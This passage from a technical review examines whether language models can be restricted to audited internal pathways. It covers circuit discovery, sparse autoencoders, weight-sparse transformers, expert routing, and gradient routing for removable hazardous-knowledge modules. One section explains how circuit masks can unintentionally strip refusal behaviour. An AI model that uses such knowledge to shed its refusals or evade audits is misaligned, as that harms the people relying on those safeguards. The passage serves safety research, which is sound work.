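Each v is a direction in the dictionary, and f is how strongly that direction is present on the current input. For most directions, f is zero. The term b is the same for every input, and the error term ε is whatever the dictionary does not reconstruct.

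To create a flaw, the researchers trained the classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, and the classifier came to rely on it. They found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions. For each feature, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words whose probability it changed. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to a person's profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero. They did this without any labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

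The table gives results on a balanced set of biographies. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so a classifier that ignored gender would score about 50%. The last column shows the lowest accuracy among the four groups, one of which is male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
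| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Although the retraining used only the original skewed biographies, the resulting classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced ones. Marks and colleagues also tried replacing human judgement with an automatic rule, which used the balanced labels to pick the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. Overall accuracy was 88.5%, the same as with human judgement, but accuracy on the worst group was lower, at 62.9%. They gave up on repeating SHIFT with neurons because they could make sense of almost none of them.

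SHIFT shows that people can make useful decisions about a model's internal parts, but it used a denylist, which removed only the features people rejected. Every feature outside the circuit kept running, and so did the error terms. Under an allowlist, the classifier would have had to run on only the 12 features that passed inspection. The judges had also created the gender problem, so they had a good idea of which features to distrust. The experiment tested only the choice between two professions, which is a much simpler task than writing text.

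### Computation that the features leave out

An operator who wrote an allowlist of features would have to choose between keeping the error term ε, which lets unexamined computation reach the answer, and dropping it, which removes whatever information it carried. In Pythia-70M, the error terms accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the signals.

Marks and colleagues measured how removing the error terms affected a model's performance on a grammatical task, choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject. Removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well any circuit could perform, no matter how many features it kept. Removing them from the outputs of the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

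With the error terms left in, circuits of fewer than 100 parts (features and error terms) recovered most of the model's performance on this task. Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half of it, but this comparison favors the features, because each error term counts as one part even though it is a whole vector of unexplained signal. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold for inclusion. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", the resulting circuit had 86 parts and recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance. Its faithfulness was 0.21, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with every part averaged out.

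Transcoders raise the same problem. A transcoder imitates part of the model's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes a signal the model has already computed. It is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can put transcoders in place of MLP layers to make a replacement model, then trace how one feature leads to another without going through the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues (2025), among others, have used this approach to draw graphs of larger computations.

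A transcoder only approximates a layer's output, so analysts often add the difference back as an error term. This is reasonable for explaining a single answer, because the graph shows how much of it remains unexplained. But it doesn't work for restricting a model, because computing the error term requires running the original layer, including every neuron the operator wanted to cut. The operator would have to run the replacement without error terms and accept the loss in quality, which can build up as one layer's inaccuracies feed into the next.

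### Splitting the weights into simpler units

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured how much of this loss builds up when they replace a whole model. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two matrices, A and B, whose entries are mostly zero, rather than training a second network to imitate the first. As in the rank limits of Rauba and colleagues, the output becomes a sum of separate contributions, here one from each unit, which consists of a column of A and the matching row of B. Because of the zeros, each unit reads from only a few places and writes to only a few. To cut a unit, the software fixes the number that the unit computes from its inputs at its average value and leaves the other units' contributions unchanged.

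Yan and colleagues cap the number of nonzero entries in A and B, and choose the entries to make the product as accurate as possible on a sample of vectors that the model produces. When they instead split the same matrix exactly, using factors without zeros, they needed more connections to preserve the same behaviour than with the sparse factors.

They first replaced one MLP matrix at a time, in models from GPT-2 small up to Qwen3.5-27B. Their method stayed as close to the original model as a transcoder did, with less than 1% of the data, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections to reach the same task score. But these tests left the rest of the model unchanged, so they do not show that a 27-billion-parameter model can run on a small part of itself.

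In the more relevant test, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, leaving about a third of the weights nonzero. Small errors in each layer accumulated, giving the replacement a perplexity of about 49 on general text. Retraining the surviving values lowered this to about 31, as good as a model with the same number of nonzero weights that was trained from the start on about 140 times as much text. However, matching another sparse model is a lower standard than matching the original GPT-2.

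Yan and colleagues then extracted circuits from this replacement for four tasks: comparing years, copying names, choosing pronouns and completing the documentation of a Python function. The circuits worked on all four, but the main score divides a circuit's performance by that of the replacement rather than of GPT-2 itself, so a circuit could score 100% while lacking everything GPT-2 had lost in the conversion. They measured perplexity before cutting the replacement down to a circuit and task performance afterwards. An operator would also need general measurements after the cut.

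An auditor would also find that the units in a circuit are not always clearly related to its task. Yan and colleagues split the output matrices of all the MLP layers in GPT-2 small into a total of 9,208 units, and inspected six that ranked highly for comparing years. Four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to grammar or names. Before approving the arithmetic circuit, an auditor would have to work out what those two were doing in it, or remove them and test what changed.

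### Silencing weak neurons

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tested how well Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, runs on a fraction of its neurons, using general text instead of one task. For each token, they kept the neurons with the strongest activations and set the others to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the model's loss, its average penalty for mispredicting the next token, by only 2.9%.

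This suggests that a large model uses only a small part of itself at any moment. Keeping only the most active neurons is a much weaker restriction than an allowlist, because the software chooses them again for every token and never bars any permanently. Removing weak activity could still help auditors, because Tigges and colleagues found that the strongest activations matter most to the model and are also the easiest to describe. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

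Loss rose only slightly, but not every ability was preserved equally well. Tigges and colleagues restored reasoning separately, using what they call double-negative activations. A neuron in this model multiplies two signals, and the term apparently refers to cases where both are negative. Their product is then positive but usually small, so a rule that keeps only strong activations would tend to discard it.

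The 92.2% figure also leaves out part of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire left the shared expert, which runs on every token, untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, including the shared expert's, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

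inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models. In each of four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, or about 14,000 per token, and the largest needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. An auditor's workload depends on the number, and a fixed mask would need more neurons still, because it has to serve every token.

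Counting strong activations is a crude way to find the neurons a task needs, and a targeted search can do better. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful. Factual knowledge may be harder to confine to a small circuit. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, because the model recalls the fact through several paths. The neurons on those paths generally represent related concepts, so an auditor might be able to interpret them, but would have many to check for each fact.

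### From one task to general ability

Some recent work has cut models down for tasks closer to commercial use. Deus Experiments' *How do models lose weight without crying?* describes specialist models extracted from existing ones without training any weights. One of them, a command-line agent extracted from Qwen3.8-27B, solved 77.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 74.7% for the full model. Its file was 36% of the size of the original.

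This is better evidence that a reduced model can do useful work than a grammar task is. It is less clear how much of the model each specialist can do without, because file size is a poor guide. Another specialist, a classifier, keeps 48 of every 128 experts, but its file is only 8.6% of the original's size, so much of the saving presumably comes from storing each number less precisely. The group chose which parts to keep by how well they performed, which is no reason for an auditor to approve them.

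A high average can also hide a failure on one dataset. A specialist that detects AI-written text kept 99.76% of the full model's correct decisions across two datasets combined, but on one of them it missed the two-point margin that Deus Experiments had set.

The same thing can happen with a model's loss on general text. Suppose a model's average loss is 2.5 and one token in a thousand calls for a rare skill. If a mask destroys that skill and the loss on those tokens rises from 1 to 6, the average rises by 0.005, or 0.2%. A mask could destroy fourteen such skills and still raise the average loss by less than Goodfire's 2.9%.

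*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* gives a real example of two cuts that did similar average damage but had different effects. The first cut zeroed the negative input values of a small set of neurons, chosen for their unusual role, and made the model much worse at grammar. The second zeroed the negative input values of many more neurons elsewhere, enough to match the first cut's damage to perplexity. It left grammar largely intact but did more harm than the first on tests of other abilities. An operator who compared the two cuts by perplexity alone would have thought them equivalent.

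Operators need to test the masked model separately on each ability they promise to customers, because the full model's benchmark scores don't apply to it.

### Inputs outside the discovery set

Users will also send inputs unlike those that researchers used to find the circuit, and even a small difference can hurt performance. On logical expressions in CodeLlama-13B, the circuit found with solved examples lost 11.5 percentage points when the prompt gave instructions instead, although the problems were of the same kind. Part of that drop was due to the prompt, since the full model also did worse with instructions, but the full model lost only 7.25 points. Switching from instructions to solved examples raised the full model's score by 7.25 points but lowered the score of the circuit found with instructions by 4.75, so that circuit lacked whatever the full model uses to learn from the examples.

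A circuit can also fail on words that were missing from the examples used to find it. Marks and colleagues noticed that the early layers of Pythia-70M tend to contain parts that handle specific words, so a circuit found with one set of sentences may omit the parts for words that appear only in another set. When they tested their grammatical circuits on new sentences, they therefore applied them only from layer 2 onwards and left the earlier layers whole. That is fair for studying how the model handles grammar, but an operator who did the same would leave those layers unrestricted. The alternative is to find circuits with examples that cover all the words users might need.

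With 100,000 training examples of the name-copying task instead of 200, Edge Pruning's KL divergence improved from 0.25 to 0.20 at the same circuit size, and the search took only slightly longer. But the extra examples were all of the same task. Replying to Goodfire in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. A dataset of ordinary text contains few such situations, and a circuit search has no way to preserve behaviour that its dataset never brings out.

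Refusals are the most worrying case. A search such as Edge Pruning removes as many edges as it can while keeping the circuit's outputs close, on average, to the full model's over a set of prompts. If none of those prompts calls for a refusal, the search will tend to remove the edges that produce refusals, unless the task also needs them. None of the tasks used by Conmy, Bhaskar or Yan and their colleagues involved a harmful request, so high scores on those tasks are no evidence that a circuit would still refuse one.

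If the mask removes the model's ability to refuse harmful requests, the effect on safety depends on whether the approved parts can produce a harmful answer on their own. The mask may also have cut parts that such an answer would need. To keep refusals as a second line of defence, the operator would have to include harmful requests in the discovery set, have auditors approve the pathway that declines them, and repeat the safety tests with the mask in place.

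## Can a model be trained to have pathways few enough to audit?

Developers trained the models in these experiments to predict text, without rewarding them for keeping separate functions in separate parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI encouraged this separation from the start by training small transformers with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero. Circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models, and people could follow some of them weight by weight. But these models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

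### Forcing weights to zero

In an ordinary, or dense, model, every neuron can read from and write to every dimension of the residual stream. Gao and colleagues call these dimensions channels. A neuron with only a few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few channels, so the model is less able to spread one concept across many of them.

After each training step, the software keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The software also lets only about a quarter of the signals at each point in the model be active at once. A table of how strongly each token predicts the next one stays dense, so the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. An allowlist would have to include that table, but its meaning is easy to check.

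Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening it while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and predictions, because there were more possible places for the connections.

### Learning the masks

The models learned from Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to them in different ways.

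Each component of the model is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. This division is much finer than most circuit researchers use. In the circuits that Edge Pruning found, for example, an entire MLP layer was one component, containing thousands of unexamined neurons.

To find a circuit, they learned a switch for each component, much as Edge Pruning does for each edge. Component i has a number τᵢ between −1 and 1, and it runs when τᵢ is positive. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

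task loss + λ · (number of components switched on)

where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A switch that jumps from off to on gives no gradient to learn from, so the search uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The final circuit is the smallest that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

Each component outside the circuit always outputs its average value over the training text, whatever the prompt or token. An operator could do the same. Cutting so much of the model also distorts its confidence, which Gao and colleagues corrected by rescaling the final scores separately for each task. This step would be harder to copy, because an operator using one mask for many tasks would need a single correction that suited all of them.

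The 16-fold difference is an average over the tasks, comparing a sparse and a dense model with similar loss on the training text. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, cutting the circuit and leaving everything else intact. Performance on the tasks fell severely, so the rest of the model could not easily replace the circuit. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, backup heads had replaced the name movers almost completely.

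### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The circuit for closing strings has 12 components and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

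The two neurons and the two attention channels that read them have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9. Studying this task does not show what the other 32 do. When Gao and colleagues checked the circuit's components on the whole range of training text, only some kept exactly the same meaning.

Auditors who approved these four components based on this task would therefore have examined less than a quarter of their connections. If a mask listed only components, any of the other 32 edges that led to another approved component could still carry signals. The operator could block all 32 edges by setting their weights to zero. Unlike an edge mask in an ordinary transformer, this adds no overhead at run time. But another approved task may need some of those edges. Auditors would then have to check what the two circuits do together, as well as what each does alone.

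### A circuit that people understand and that still fails

A second task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, and an attention head then averages that signal over all the tokens so far. If the average is high, which indicates nesting, a second head makes the model write two closing brackets.

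An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 at every other token. Two brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but two brackets in 40 tokens average 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. The circuit can therefore compute a lower nesting depth for a long nested list than for a short flat one.

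Gao and colleagues predicted two failures from this mechanism and found both in the full model. On long nested lists, the model wrote one bracket instead of two. It wrote two instead of one when a comment before a flat list contained unmatched opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, so it was not unique to sparse training.

A model restricted by an allowlist would run this circuit exactly as approved and still produce broken code. The audit shows where the circuit stops working, so auditors could approve it for short lists only, or reject it. They could not have learned this limit from the circuit's score on its own task, which was good.

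Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day understanding each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. The six channels in their account of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the account leaves out another 59 attention channels and neurons, which have 1,217 more edges. At a day per circuit, one person would need about four years to understand the circuits in a product that relied on 1,000 such behaviours, and more time to check how the circuits interact.

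### When the mask changes what the parts do

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Drori also found that the circuits often did not show what the full model was doing.

One test used a rule the model had no reason to learn. On sentences of the form "when Leo ran away, he", Drori searched for a mask that would make the model continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 components were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she". For the arbitrary rule, the search had built a new behaviour out of components that served other purposes.

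Applying a mask can change what the remaining components do, as well as remove abilities. One component that responded to male names in the full model responded to female names, with the opposite sign, once the rest was cut. Auditors would therefore need to examine the components with the mask in place, since that is how the deployed model would run.

Another test used sentences such as "when Mia was at the store, Leo urged her", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for the search, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could pick the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In many of the resulting circuits, the mask had replaced a working rule with one that works only when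 the two people have opposite genders. When both people had the same gender, these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

Drori replaced cut signals with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages. Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful, but the circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 components.

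### How many weights can anyone explain?

To approve a component for general use, auditors need to know what it does on all inputs. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how often this is possible for a single weight. They removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python rule describing those tokens. One rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

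They tested each rule by removing the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. The share of the damage that this repairs is

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_full) / (L_removed − L_full)

where L_full is the normal loss, L_removed is the loss without the weight, and L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule applies. A weight passed if its rule recovered at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. To exclude rules that were merely broad, they rejected any that applied to more than half of the text.

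The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights whose rules held reliably across ten further samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
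| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training text. Sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable rule about sixfold, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had none. Some of these weights may have a simple purpose that the method could not express, because the rules describe nearby tokens and cannot refer to meaning. Using a different language model to write the rules also changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

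A rule specifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. It can still help show that a description is too coarse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that responds to numbers and found that some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. An auditor who had approved the neuron as a number detector would not have known that it could fail on numbers of one length and work on the rest.

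### What the method costs

Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. On an H100 GPU, the circuits for dense blocks of numbers perform about 989 trillion operations per second. Scattered weights have to be handled by the rest of the chip, which performs about 60 trillion. A special-purpose chip would help but could not close the gap, because it would need room for wiring that can carry any weight to any arithmetic unit. Training is also inefficient, because the software has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, before selecting which ones to keep.

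Model size is a separate limit. Gao and colleagues could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. For comparison, GPT-2 small, from 2019, has 124 million weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this scaling limit as an open problem.

In a later comment on the different kinds of sparsity, Gao said that having to train from scratch is a drawback, but that the team accepted it because training this way makes the circuits so clean. The team's larger aim is to learn about dense models. They would like to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, and they hope to find the same circuit patterns in both kinds of model.

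They also tried to link a dense model directly to a sparse one with bridges. A bridge is a pair of simple maps, placed before each attention and MLP layer, that translate the dense model's signals into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and its bridges together so that a computation could start in one model and finish in the other with nearly the same prediction. Then they changed one channel they understood in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. When they altered the channel for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark after a double one. A similar change made the dense model more likely to predict a colon at the end of a line, but the effect was smaller.

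Bridges could help auditors understand a dense model, but they would not restrict it to audited pathways, because the dense model still uses all its weights when it answers, whatever the mask on its sparse partner. The operator could deploy the sparse partner instead, but would then need all the compute that a sparse model requires. To use less compute, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow and important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. That might help auditors decide which parts of the dense model to examine first.

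### Cheaper kinds of sparsity

Researchers have since found ways to simplify a model with less compute by restricting something other than the number of weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) reduced how often tokens exchange information in models that had already been trained. An attention head normally lets each token draw a little information from every earlier one. The researchers added a gate to each of these links and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss under a set limit.

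GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%, with only slightly higher loss than before. Explaining most of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task required 9 attention heads, down from 61. Across several tasks, circuits needed 5 to 97 times fewer links.

This takes far less compute than training from scratch, and it works on a model many times larger than the weight-sparse ones. But it restricts much less of the model. The MLP layers remain dense, and the gates depend on the input, so a link closed for one prompt may open for another. Draye and colleagues warn against treating the sparse circuits as complete explanations.

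Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the MLP layers instead. Only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can fire on any token. They trained the model on short children's stories, then asked a language model to describe neurons and predict when they would fire. The predictions were 87% accurate, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

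For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its normal probability. Korznikov and colleagues tried 15 more sentences and reached that level with at most 50 neurons in 14 of them. The median circuit had 12 neurons. But each circuit explains only one prediction, and the attention layers ran in full. With the 11 neurons removed, "eat" still had about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons could partly support the same prediction.

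Their most useful result for an operator concerns the price of sparsity. Across 35 models of different widths and limits, the loss followed a simple formula, in which M is the width and K is the number of neurons allowed to fire:

loss ≈ 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

By this formula, a model that goes from 64 active neurons per layer to 8 can make up the lost quality by becoming about 2.3 times wider. That is a modest increase, if the formula holds beyond five-layer models trained on children's stories.

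### Do experts make sparsity affordable?

Mixture-of-experts models avoid scattered weights because each expert is a dense block. Gao and colleagues hope that combining experts with sparse weights would make their models easier to interpret and reduce the compute they need. An ordinary mixture of experts would be even easier to restrict if auditors could approve each expert as a unit.

Researchers disagree about how specialized a model's experts are. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared 12 models by testing how well a single neuron could identify each of 58 concepts. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage grew as the router chose a smaller share of the experts. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as narrow specialists, such as one that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

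Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, came to nearly the opposite view by studying what makes the router choose an expert. For each expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group. The average was 11.3 groups, against about 16.6 if the features had been assigned at random. They interpret this as superposition at the level of experts, in which one expert can handle unrelated subjects because those subjects seldom come up together.

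Both results can be true. Herbst and colleagues looked for the best neuron for each concept, anywhere in the model, which shows that clean neurons exist but not that a typical expert handles only one subject. An auditor has to account for everything an approved expert does, and an expert approved for its work on LaTeX could also handle ten other subjects, so Lasy and colleagues' finding matters more here.

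Part of the difficulty is that all the experts in a layer write to the same channels. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave each expert its own channel. Each layer has 768 small experts, and each expert reads the whole residual stream but adds a number to only one of its 768 channels. The router picks 38 experts for each token. To measure readability, the researchers had a language model describe what each channel responds to, then scored how much better each description fitted its own channel than another one.

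| Model | Parameters | Loss on new text | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.220 | 0.268 |
| Separate channels | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

The new design predicted text slightly better than the dense model and ran at 97.7% of its speed, so its main drawback is the memory needed for 2.6 times as many parameters. It was a good deal less accurate than the ordinary mixture of experts, but more readable. The ordinary mixture's channels were no easier to describe than random directions, which suggests that routing alone does not make a model's outputs readable.

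A model with separate channels still does not have separate pathways, because attention and later layers can combine the experts' outputs. Mankash and colleagues traced the prompt "A right angle is 90", which the model continues with "degrees", through four channels whose descriptions all concerned numbers or measurement. Cutting all four lowered the probability of "degrees" only from 71.5% to 67.0%. The other 718 channel outputs active at that token, together with the attention layers, could still produce the answer.

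## Can hazardous capabilities be routed into parts that can be removed?

An operator who only wants to remove one hazardous capability doesn't need to understand the whole model. A denylist is enough if the capability sits in parts that software can cut without damaging the rest. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, so several research groups have changed training to make a capability collect in parts they chose beforehand. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, cutting such a part worked about as well as never training on the hazardous text. The results are weaker when researchers start from an already trained model, whose hazardous knowledge is already spread out.

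### Choosing which weights learn from which text

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the weight changed. Software computes gradients backwards from the output, passing them from each component to the components that fed it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, put a switch on each step of this backward pass:

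gradient at v = Σ α · (gradient at u) · (rate at which u changes with v)

The sum runs over every component u that reads from component v, and the value of α depends on the training example. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Where α is 0, no learning signal from the example passes through that connection. The forward pass doesn't change, so the whole model helps predict the text even though only part of it learns from the example.

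Cloud and colleagues used this method to make a capability removable. They added neurons to some of a model's layers, trained the model from scratch while routing the unwanted text to the added neurons, and then deleted those neurons. In one test, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and treated the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands as unwanted.

Data filtering, which leaves the unwanted text out of training, is simpler, but it depends on finding all of that text. When some of the forest stories had no label, the filter let them through and the model learned from them. In that case, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, although it also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

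Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the new neurons. Those features also respond to similar unlabelled text and reduce the model's error on it, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. In a 303-million-parameter model, they confined what the model learned about predicting the token "California" to one channel of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that channel included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Absorption helps a developer whose labels are incomplete, but it also means the developer does not fully control what the removable part contains.

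In their largest test, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the deletion initially did more damage on general text than on biology. A short round of training on web text repaired most of this damage. After the researchers also retrained the model on two hazardous examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text but only 0.03 above it on web text. The deletion therefore had an effect specific to biology, but one much smaller than the initial increase of 1.69.

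Removing part of a model does less damage if the model has been trained to work without that part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, included this kind of training in a method called selective gradient masking. They reserved a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and used the label on each piece of text to determine which weights training on that text could change.

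| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Run and learn | Run but do not learn |
| Labelled as wanted | Set to zero | Run and learn |
| No label | Run and learn | Run and learn |

The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, with biology as a stand-in for a hazardous subject. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. With the reserved weights removed, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, at any given level of performance on other subjects. This is probably because articles on other subjects also contain some biology, which a filter that sorts whole articles lets through. The method made training on general subjects about 5% less efficient.

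Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to see how quickly they would relearn biology. Their model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to match a model with nothing removed. A model trained with the strictest filter, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, needed the same amount. It took only 13 million tokens for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal signals on unwanted text.

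They also measured how much unlabelled material leaks into the rest of the model. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the part meant to hold Spanish, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though even the largest of these is very small.

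### One model with sixteen configurations

A developer may want to give a vetted laboratory the capability that everyone else has to do without. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a model that can do both. Their method, published in July 2026, is called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It adds small groups of extra neurons to every MLP layer, one group for each hazardous domain. With four domains, the output of a layer is

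output = E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + m₃E₃(x) + m₄E₄(x) + m₅E₅(x)

E₁ is the core MLP, which always runs. The other terms are the modules, and each m is a switch that the operator sets to 1 or 0. Four switches give 16 configurations from one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

During GRAM's training, the label on the text, rather than a learned router, determines which modules run. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the text, but the rest of the model learns from it only with a probability that the developer sets. On general text, the core always learns, and occasionally a randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core works well with or without modules.

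In their main test, Roland and colleagues set the first probability to 50% and the second to 20%, so the general weights learned from about half of the hazardous batches. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen during such batches, which is the strictest version of the rule. Relaxing the rule makes the model better at virology when the module is on, but the model also retains more virology knowledge when the module is off.

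The model in the main test had 800 million parameters, plus 49.2 million in each module. It was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, and on about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code.

Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They find the point in an ordinary model's training at which it had the same loss as the model being tested, then divide the compute used up to that point by the compute for the whole run. A ratio of 0.5 means the tested model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. Because loss falls fastest early in training, this can correspond to a fairly small difference in loss.

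The table shows their results from a smaller test, in which they trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories and used four story topics in place of hazardous domains. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on a few stories from the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
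| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA here means training a model on general text only, freezing it, then training a small add-on (an adapter) for each topic. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text. The filtered model still reached 0.78 on topics it had never seen, because predicting a story mostly requires general English. GRAM's results were close to filtering's in every column. Fine-tuning reversed nearly all of the unlearning.

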